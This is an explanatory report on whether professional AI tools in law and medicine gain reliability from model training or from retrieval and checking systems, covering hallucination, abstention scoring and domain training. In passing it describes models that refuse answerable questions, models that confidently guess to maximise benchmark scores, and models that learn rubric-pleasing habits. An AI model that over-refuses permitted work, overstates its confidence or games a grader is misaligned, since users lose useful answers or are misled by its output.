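# Building reliability into AI models or around them: the evidence from law and medicine

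## What is the difference between a reliable model and a reliable system?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns in the very large body of text it was trained on. Lawyers use these models for research and drafting, and doctors use them to look up treatments and summarise notes. The models can produce false statements in fluent prose, and they can cite real sources for things those sources do not contain. Both faults are called hallucination.

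A product for professionals usually combines a general-purpose model, trained for many kinds of task rather than for a particular profession, with software that searches a document collection, passes the results to the model and sometimes checks the model's output. A developer who wants fewer errors can take a training-time approach and train the model further, which changes its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output). The developer can also take a system-level approach, which changes the software and working procedures around the model but not its parameters.

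### One question, from query to lawyer

For thirty years, US courts applied the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* to state restrictions on abortion. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, and courts now apply rational basis review, which is much easier for the state to satisfy. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lexis+ AI, the research tool of the legal publisher LexisNexis, gave the old standard when asked about this point. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned, and relied on its description of *Casey*. LexisNexis's own symbol for a case that is still good law appeared beside the link.

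An answer of this kind passes through six steps, and training reaches only some of them.

| Step | What happens | What training the model can change | What the surrounding system can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The lawyer types a question; in some tools the model turns it into search terms | How well the model phrases the search | The instructions, and any form that asks for court and date |
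| Search | A search program ranks documents against the query | Nothing, if the search program is separate | The collection, the search method, limits by court and date |
| Passages | Software pastes the best-ranked extracts into the model's input | Nothing | The number, length and order of the extracts |
| Draft | The model writes an answer with citations | How the model uses the extracts, and when it declines | The instructions and everything else in the input |
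| Check | A verifier (a program, model or procedure) tests the draft | Nothing directly | Which checks run, and what follows a failure |
| Lawyer | The lawyer opens the sources and decides what to rely on | Nothing | How easily the lawyer can see and test the sources |

The abortion answer could have gone wrong at several of these steps. A search that favoured recent authority might have retrieved *Dobbs*. A better-trained model might have recognised that *Casey* had been overruled, even while reading about it in *Reynolds*. The status symbol was accurate for *Reynolds* but did not cover *Casey*, the case the answer depended on.

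Outsiders can seldom tell which step failed, because the publishers show which documents were found but not the exact text the model received. Despite this limit, Magesh and colleagues assigned likely causes to the hallucinations in their main test, allowing more than one per answer. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of hallucinations for Lexis+ AI and 20% for its rival, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. So the two products, sold for the same job in 2024, needed rather different fixes.

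### How training and retrieval work

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes model training as a series of stages that move from the generic to the specific. In pre-training, by far the largest stage, the model processes an enormous general collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The resulting base model is fluent and broadly informed but not yet suited to any task. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites further training on a large collection of radiological images as an example of fine-tuning.

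In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward. The reward may represent human preferences or something a program can verify, such as the answer to a sum.

None of these stages stores the law in a form that anyone can look up or amend. Courts applied *Casey* for thirty years before it was overruled, so training data drawn from their judgments contains far more text supporting the old rule than the new one. Training also stops on some date, so it leaves out later decisions.

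Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, gives a language model text from a document collection along with the user's question. The software first cuts the collection into short passages. To choose among them, it may match keywords or use an embedding model, a separate trained model that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model does the same for the question, and the software picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It then sends those passages to the language model with the question. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book examination. A model asked for the year of an obscure case can read it in the retrieved record, whereas it might otherwise produce a plausible year from its training.

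Similar wording is a poor guide to legal authority. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding term with a different meaning. The model may also still follow its training instead of the passage it is given, particularly where a special rule departs from a common one.

### Four measures that come apart

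"Reliable" covers at least four properties:

- Factual accuracy: whether a statement is true, as judged by experts or against a reference answer.
- Citation support: the share of an answer's claims that its cited sources back up.
- Completeness: the share of the points a good answer needs that the answer contains.
- Abstention: declining to answer because knowledge or evidence is insufficient.

Magesh and colleagues illustrate the difference between a true answer and a supported one by asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is true and supported. The same answer citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is true but misgrounded, meaning that its source does not support it. The abortion answer has roughly the opposite fault, since it was false but might well pass a checker that only compared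 its wording with *Reynolds*.

Researchers define support differently. Magesh and colleagues count a citation as misgrounded if the authority comes from the wrong jurisdiction or is no longer valid. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), a test of 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, counts an answer as grounded if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not those passages are relevant. The same answer can pass under one definition and fail under the other, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

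An answer can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true and properly cited. For example, it might give a doctor the correct starting dose of the diabetes drug metformin and cite a guideline for it, but leave out the need to check the patient's kidney function. In law, an omission can reverse the meaning of an answer. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* when describing a Missouri statute that made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, but left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the statute in that case.

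Error rates are hard to compare when tools can decline to answer, and they are a poor measure of a tool's usefulness unless we also know how often it answers. In the 2024 test, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading information on a little over one query in six. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about a fifth accurately because it refused to answer, or left out its citations, on most of the rest.

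### An invented example of 100 questions

A hypothetical example shows how the model and the system both contribute to errors. Suppose lawyers ask a tool 100 questions, and its search misses the deciding source for 20 of them. The model declines to answer 5 of those 20 and answers the other 15, getting 9 wrong. For the remaining 80 questions, the search finds the source, but the model still gets 4 wrong. In total, the lawyers receive 13 wrong answers and 5 refusals.

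The developer could now improve the search so that it misses half as many sources, train the model to abstain on 75% of misses, up from 25%, or do both. Fractions are averages over many such sets of questions.

| | Wrong | Unanswered | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13 | 5 | 82 |
| Half as many search misses | 9 | 2.5 | 88.5 |
| Abstention on misses raised to 75% | 7 | 15 | 78 |
| Both changes | 6 | 7.5 | 86.5 |

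In general, for *N* questions:

Wrong = *N* × [*m* × *a* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × *e*]

Unanswered = *N* × *m* × (1 − *a*)

Here *m* is the share of questions for which the search misses the deciding source, *a* is the share of those questions that the model answers anyway, *w* is the share of those answers that are wrong, and *e* is the error rate when the source is present.

More abstention leaves fewer wrong answers than better search does, but it also gives four fewer right answers and ten more refusals than the starting point. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses a score that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal, and minus *k* points for a wrong answer. With *k* at 4, a tool should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right, and better search scores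 slightly higher in the invented example, by 52.5 points to 50. More abstention scores higher once *k* exceeds 5.25, and a lawyer facing sanctions for a false citation could easily set *k* above that.

The effects of the two repairs also overlap. Halving the misses removes 4 errors if the model still answers most of the questions it should decline, but only 1 if the model has already become cautious. How much of the improvement from 13 to 6 is attributed to search therefore depends on which change the developer made first.

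The formula rests on assumptions that real tools break:

- *The model answers whenever the source is present.* Some tools are too cautious for that. In pilot runs by Do Rosario and colleagues, a third of one product's failures were refusals although the answer was in the retrieved text.
- *Extra refusals fall at random on right and wrong answers.* A model that declined exactly the questions it would get wrong would bring the total down to 4 errors, and one that declined the wrong questions could leave 9.
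- *Rescued questions are no harder than the rest.* Sources that are hard to find may well belong to questions that are hard to answer, in which case better search saves fewer errors than the table shows.
- *A miss leaves the model with nothing useful and nothing harmful.* A search usually returns something, and it may mislead. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one. As the title records, instructing small models to abstain did not protect them.
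- *The model's caution stays the same when the system changes.* Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found otherwise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it; for Gemini 1.5 Pro the figures were 100% and 19%. Those models are now old, but the finding means that *a* belongs partly to the system, even though it looks like a trait of the model.

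Published figures for the quantities in the formula vary widely. Butler and Butler's search programs missed the marked passage for between 14 and 48 of 100 questions, although another passage sometimes served as well. Do Rosario and colleagues took 18 general-knowledge questions whose answers were missing from the collection and put each one three times to three commercial products. Google's product answered 53 of the 54 times, and 20 of those answers were wrong. OpenAI's answered 12 times, with 6 wrong, and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times, with 3 wrong. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai and used only 18 questions, so the only reliable result is the gap between Google's 53 answers and the other two totals.

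### Who argues for the model and who for the system

The best-known case for looking beyond the model is a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety depends on context the model lacks. Its central example is a phishing email whose text looks like any other message. The harm lies in a linked web page that the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The essay is mainly about misuse. It leaves reliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside its scope and adds that for such harms "studying models makes sense", though people sometimes stretch its argument to cover professional advice. Part of the reasoning does apply there, because a model cannot take account of a ruling issued after its training, or of the lawyer's jurisdiction, unless something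 supplies that information. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either do not help. That seems the sounder starting point for law and medicine.

In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) observe that more and more of the best results come from compound systems, which handle a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search program or other tools. Developers can change a system faster than they can retrain a model. They can also feed it current data and filter its output, whereas training can almost never guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour. In one of their examples, Medprompt, the general-purpose model GPT-4 was placed in a procedure that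 looked up similar solved questions, then generated and judged up to 11 answers. Medprompt beat specialised medical models such as Med-PaLM, but those models ran with simpler prompting, so the comparison cannot show how well a medically trained model would have done with the same procedure.

Legal publishers hold that professional work needs a model trained for it. Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson* presents the company's own legal model as a remedy for general-purpose answers that are confident and subtly wrong. The company sells the product that runs on this model, which is a reason to wait for outside evidence. Its staff have also used similar language to describe systems. Schilder's *Why legal professionals need purpose-built agentic AI* rests much of its case on authoritative databases, verification and points where a person can step in, which are all parts of a system. A buyer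 who reads "purpose-built" on a legal product should ask whether the vendor built the model, the system around it, or both.

Experiments that swap parts of a system do not settle whether reliability comes from the model or from what is built around it, because the result depends on which parts the experimenters swap. Butler and Butler found that changing the embedding model moved average correctness by as much as 20 points, while switching between two similarly strong language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, moved it by 1.6. (Their company, Isaacus, sells the embedding model that came first.) *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares eight legal systems over a wider range of language models. The best paired a plain keyword search with GPT-5, and the worst systems, built on the small model Llama3-8B, hallucinated in nearly half of their answers.

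### Training a model to search

Training a model to use a search tool belongs to both approaches. The model's output can include a search request, which the software runs before adding the results to the model's input. During reinforcement learning, the model makes many complete attempts at a question, each with its own searches and final answer, and the scoring rule rewards the attempts that end well. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards of this sort for faithful use of sources and accurate citation. This is training because it changes the model's parameters, but the new skill is useful only while a search tool is attached, and it may suit one tool better than another. Zaharia and colleagues recommend tuning a model to write queries that work for its particular search program.

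In the 2024 legal test, Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful-death suit against an airline after a crash. It retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. A larger library would not have helped much, because the tool had to identify the legal issue before it could search for the right material.

In the formula, this kind of training can lower three terms at once: the share of missed sources, the share of misses that the model answers anyway, and the error rate on good sources. Comparing the finished product with a bare general-purpose model cannot separate these effects. An experimenter would need to test at least four versions (the original and retrained models, each with and without the search tool) and report both refusals and errors for each.

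## Can training teach a model to say it does not know?

A model that declines the questions it would get wrong sends fewer errors to the lawyer or doctor, but many models answer when they should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how developers train and test models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

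### Why models guess

Pre-training adjusts a model until its output resembles its training text. A person's birthday may appear in that text only once, perhaps in an obituary, and no pattern would let the model work out the date from other facts. The model does learn that a date follows "was born on", so it supplies a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model will produce errors even if its training text contains none.

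The proof uses the model's own probabilities to sort true statements from false ones. Take a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then:

Error rate ≥ 2 × *c* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *c* is the share of statements that this sorting gets wrong, *V* is the number of valid responses to a question, and *E* is the number of false ones. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and their frequency in the training data. Pre-training tends to make *δ* small. A birthday question has 364 false responses and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the sorting gets 10% of statements wrong and *δ* is zero, the model must give a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

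For facts that follow no pattern, the proof gives a rule of thumb that a model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the data altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Much of the law is probably like this, since a trial court's ruling on a minor procedural point may appear in the training data once or never. But rarity does not explain every invention. Models have often made up academic references, even though real ones usually appear in many places. In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases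 do. Invented case citations may well have the same cause.

The proof covers only the base model. A simple program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise responds "I don't know" never hallucinates, so later training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often leaves them in place because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

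OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that tests contribute to hallucinations only indirectly. They do so when developers keep the training methods and models that score best. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, because it scored slightly higher on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

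*AbstentionBench* (2025), which collects many sets of questions that a model should decline to answer, tested one model at each stage of its later training. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could verify made the model worse at declining such questions.

### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

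*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score for answering, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel to leave *p* > *t*, so answering is the better choice exactly when the model's confidence *p* is above the threshold *t*.

At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) A model with confidence 0.6 can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. It should answer if the threshold is 0.5.

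| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at confidence 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Examinations have long used penalties for wrong answers, like the *k* of Do Rosario and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the penalty in the question itself, and should do so in the mainstream tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence on which models developers prefer. A stated penalty also makes clear how cautious the model should be, which depends on the task. A lawyer collecting possible arguments may want every guess, while one checking a brief before filing may want only near-certainties. However, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, users rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions, so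 the vendor of a professional product would have to set one for them.

### From scoring rule to training reward

Reinforcement learning needs a scoring rule, so a developer can use this one as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do so. TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, which fixes the confidence threshold at 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper proposes training one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues want from tests.

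TruthRL uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose three of eight attempts are right, three are wrong and two are abstentions. If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.375, so the abstentions fall below it and training makes them rarer. If wrong answers score −3 instead, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions are above it and training makes them more common, though it favours right answers even more strongly.

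A developer can also reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. One standard formula, the Brier score, penalises the model by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, its expected penalty is lowest when it states 60% (0.24, compared with 0.40 if it states 100%). The software around the model can then apply whatever confidence threshold the user needs.

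Other methods estimate confidence without asking the model to state it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and bases the reward on how much they agree. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains a model to answer from supplied documents or respond "I don't know", and measures confidence as the average probability the model gave to each piece of text in its answer. That average takes little compute, but it can obscure a low probability for one important word. In "The limitation period is six years", for example, grammar makes most of the words nearly certain. If "six" has a probability of only 0.4 and the other five words have 0.97 each, the average is still 0.875.

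All of these methods assume that the model's internal probabilities carry some information about whether its answers are right. They did for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that across 1,000 trials the model abstained more often when its confidence was low, although it had no instruction about a threshold. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor tested, including the difficulty of the question. So training does not have to create this signal, but it can damage it. Base models often have well-calibrated probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues note that later training may move them away from the true frequencies.

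### The price in unanswered questions

An experiment in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues measures the trade-off between errors and refusals. It used a check around the model rather than further training, but the trade-off is of the same kind. Four models each answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice. Each model then compared its two answers, kept the first if they agreed and abstained if they did not. The published scores imply the following results before and after the check, in percent of all questions.

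| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer earns one point, the check improves the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. The other three models lost fewer right answers for each wrong one avoided. Yet accuracy fell for all four, so a developer judged on accuracy would have rejected the check.

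The experimenters also told the models the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1, this instruction alone raised GPT-5's net score from 5 points per 100 questions to 18, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than always answering "I don't know".

In medicine, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models with and without an option to abstain on MedQA and AMBOSS, two sets of medical exam questions. In one set of results for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the option lowered accuracy from 42% to 29%, and the model abstained on 24% of questions. Per 100 questions, it gave 13 fewer right answers and 11 fewer wrong ones. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have removed about 10 right answers and 14 wrong ones. In another set of results,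 the model abstained on fewer than 3% of questions and made about as many errors as it did without the option. Stronger models may well do better, but the experiment suggests that a medical tool's caution should not be judged by how often it declines to answer.

### How often late-2026 models abstain

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises guessing. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. Their company, Artificial Analysis, has since dropped the questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering a question raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

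Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026. It answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it was wrong on about 12% and declined or answered only in part on about 9%. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined or answered only in part.

When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did not answer correctly, by contrast, it gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer. Its net score must be no higher than 64, the third-place score, so it got at most about 66% of questions right and declined or partly answered about a third or more. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 points instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2's score would drop to about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it as long as it got about half of the questions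 right. A user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer might therefore prefer Gemini.

Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. The name is easy to misread, because a model that knows very little can have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

A new model can abstain less often than its predecessor. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. The newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anyone who had designed a review procedure around how often Mythos 5 abstained would have needed to test the procedure again with the new model.

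### A judge of legal answers

A model that answers questions from retrieved documents should decline when the documents do not contain the answer, even if it has a plausible one from training. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tried to teach this distinction to reward models, which score other models' answers. They did not train models that answer clients, nor did they test whether their reward models lead to better answers.

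They used the 100 questions on Victorian criminal law in Butler and Butler's test, Legal RAG Bench, and built six sets of passages for each question. Three sets contained the deciding passage and nine distractors. The other three left out the deciding passage and contained ten distractors, none from the same part of the source book as that passage. They chose the distractors at random, by keyword search or by a search by meaning.

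Four language models answered every question from every set of passages, which produced 2,400 answers. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each one. An abstention ranked above any attempt to answer if the deciding passage was missing, and below it if the passage was present. When the passage was present, attempts were ranked against each other by support in the passages, then correctness, then completeness. Comparing the answers two at a time and discarding ties left 1,220 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Of these, 940 were for training, 124 for development and 156 for testing.

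The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability that a model gives to the better answer of a pair relative to the worse one. In the test, the model passes if it scores the better answer higher, so random choice gets 50%. These are the results for Ministral-8B, a small open model:

| Training data | Better answer preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
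| General pairs | 67.6% |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, balanced for length | 81.8% |
| General pairs, and legal pairs balanced for length | 84.9% |

The gain of 25.6 points came mostly from correcting the data. An abstention is usually much shorter than an attempted answer, so a model can learn to prefer a certain length instead of learning when the passages contain enough to answer the question. Franzone and colleagues rewrote the abstentions and the worse answers to resemble the better ones in length and structure, while keeping the original faults. With legal pairs alone, this raised the result by about 20 points without any new legal questions. General pairs, which contained no law, had helped more than the legal pairs did before they were rewritten.

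The trained models were also tested on American law. On yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose by 16.2 points, from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it almost always answered "yes", so it got all the "yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. Afterwards it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. It did get better at telling the two apart, though part of the improvement came from losing its bias towards "yes". On bar examination questions it gained only 4.3 points, well within the margin of error. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points on the housing questions and less than 1 on the bar examination, so most of the evidence that the training transfers to law comes from one model on one task.

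The labels came from language models, not lawyers. Four models mostly agreed, and rebuilding the pairs from the other models' labels preserved 91.7% of the original preferences, but language models can make the same mistake. The cases of missing evidence were also more clear-cut than in practice, because the experiment removed the passages next to the deciding one. A real search that misses the deciding passage will often return those neighbouring passages, and declining to answer is probably hardest when one of them almost answers the question.

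A developer could use such a reward model in reinforcement learning, much as Thomson Reuters rewards accurate citation in its legal model. The developer could also use it to score drafts as a separate check, without further training the model that writes them.

### When confidence is misplaced

The scoring rule works only if a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 questions but gets only 60 right. At a threshold of 0.75, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, it answers them all and scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. It would have scored zero by declining them all. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would not help, because the model's confidence is still above it and it would still answer every question.

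An error like the outdated abortion standard could survive this way, because a model may give the old test a high probability every time. Asking the model twice would not expose the error, since both answers would agree. Retraining the model with rewards for abstaining could lower its confidence only if the training questions included overruled law and the answer key was up to date.

In July 2026, Anthropic found a different fault in Claude Opus 5: in "a surprising number of cases", the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Training a model to report its confidence might help with this fault, but it cannot help when the model has no doubt to report.

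A threshold can also fail when the questions change. Suppose a vendor tunes a tool on well-documented federal law, where answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, each such answer earns 0.2 points on average. If answers with the same stated confidence are right only 50% of the time on recent state law, each one loses a point on average there, even though the tool looks just as cautious as before.

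A model may also need to abstain for different reasons. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) distinguishes between stating that a question is unanswerable for lack of information and only declining to answer it. If a lawyer leaves out the jurisdiction, or a doctor leaves out the patient's kidney function, a model cannot settle the question however much law or medicine it knows. Training on obscure facts may not teach a model to notice that these details are missing.

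*AbstentionBench* suggests that training often does not teach a model to say it does not know. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing patient information, some declined almost none of the questions they should have. Later training improved abstention in general but not on questions that lacked necessary context. More accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training ended.

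Changing how often a model abstains may be quite easy. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports in its title that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder, and a vendor can show that it has succeeded only by testing the model on questions like those its customers ask. For a legal tool, the test would include questions about recent rulings, questions about overruled cases and questions that omit the jurisdiction, with right, wrong and declined answers counted separately for each type.

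## Does training on a profession's texts and judgements make a model more reliable?

Training a model to decline hard questions doesn't add to its knowledge of law or medicine. To add knowledge, developers can use domain training, which is further training on one profession's texts, tasks or expert judgements.

### What each kind of domain training can change

Continued pre-training uses the same method as the first stage of a model's training, but on professional text such as journal articles, patient records or court judgments. It needs only the text, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. It can change the model's vocabulary and style and, with enough text, the facts it can recall. It does not teach the model to follow instructions, and it can weaken that skill in a model that already has it.

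Fine-tuning on questions and answers suits tasks with their own conventions, such as sorting the sentences of a hospital discharge summary by the kind of follow-up they require. *A Perspective for Adapting Generalist AI to Specialized Medical AI Applications* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends it when better prompts are not enough, especially for tasks that rarely appear in public text.

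Reinforcement learning can reward a model according to an expert's rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain and gives marks for each. A grader, usually another language model, applies the rubric. This training can change what the model includes in its answers, such as a warning or a question about missing information. The model may also learn habits that raise its score without helping the patient.

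### Early specialists in medicine and law

*MedLLM* (2026) traces continued pre-training in medicine back to BioBERT and PubMedBERT, small models that learned from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. In 2023 the developers of Meditron applied the method to models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, training them on 48.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines.

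Some of the best early evidence for specialisation came from *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), which compared 12 models on three tasks built from real hospital notes. In MedNLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a note. In RadQA, it finds the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report. In CLIP, it labels the follow-up instructions in a discharge summary.

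| Model | Parameters | Medical pre-training | Fine-tuned on the task | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Unknown | No | 80.5 | 61.9 | 15.4 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | None | Yes | 85.2 | 68.4 | 79.3 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Research papers and hospital notes | Yes | 90.0 | 75.9 | 80.5 |

The MedNLI figures are accuracy. The others are F1 scores, which fall if the model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

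BioClinRoBERTa beat GPT-3, a model about 500 times its size, on every task. But GPT-3 was given only a prompt, and it also lost to RoBERTa, which had seen no medical text in pre-training. Medical pre-training therefore accounts for about half of BioClinRoBERTa's lead over GPT-3 on MedNLI and RadQA, and for almost none of it on CLIP. BioClinRoBERTa's hospital notes also came from the same family of databases as the test questions, which probably helped it.

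Wang and colleagues describe Google's Med-PaLM as PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions and responses. It correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 raised this to 86.5% in 2023, but it was also built on a newer general-purpose model and used more elaborate prompting, so the 19-point gain does not isolate the effect of medical training.

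The best-known attempt in law came from OpenAI and Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. In 2024 they trained a custom model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law, starting with Delaware, then adding the rest of the United States. Lawyers at ten large firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, often because they were longer and more complete. This preference does not measure how many of the answers were wrong.

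In 2025 Harvey added general-purpose models from Anthropic and Google to its product. It reported that seven models now beat its original system on Harvey's own benchmark of legal work. Harvey moved towards choosing among general-purpose models, whereas Thomson Reuters went on to train its own legal model.

### Medical models against their own base models

A fair test of domain training compares a medical model with the same model before its medical training. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) did this for ten medical language models, including Meditron, in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They used some questions on medical knowledge and others on clinical notes.

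Jeong and colleagues chose prompts separately for each model, a precaution that earlier comparisons had mostly neglected. Trivial features of a prompt can change a model's score. On one set of questions, Clinical-Camel-70B did best when the word "Question" stood between asterisks, while its base model did best when the word followed three hash signs. A developer who tunes the prompt on the medical model and reuses it for the base model gives the medical model an advantage unrelated to its medical training. To avoid this, Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples for each model, on questions they kept apart from the final test.

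The other precaution was a statistical test, because some of the question sets are small. The one on medical genetics has only 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues redrew each set of test questions at random 10,000 times and counted a win only if the middle 95% of the resulting differences in accuracy lay above zero.

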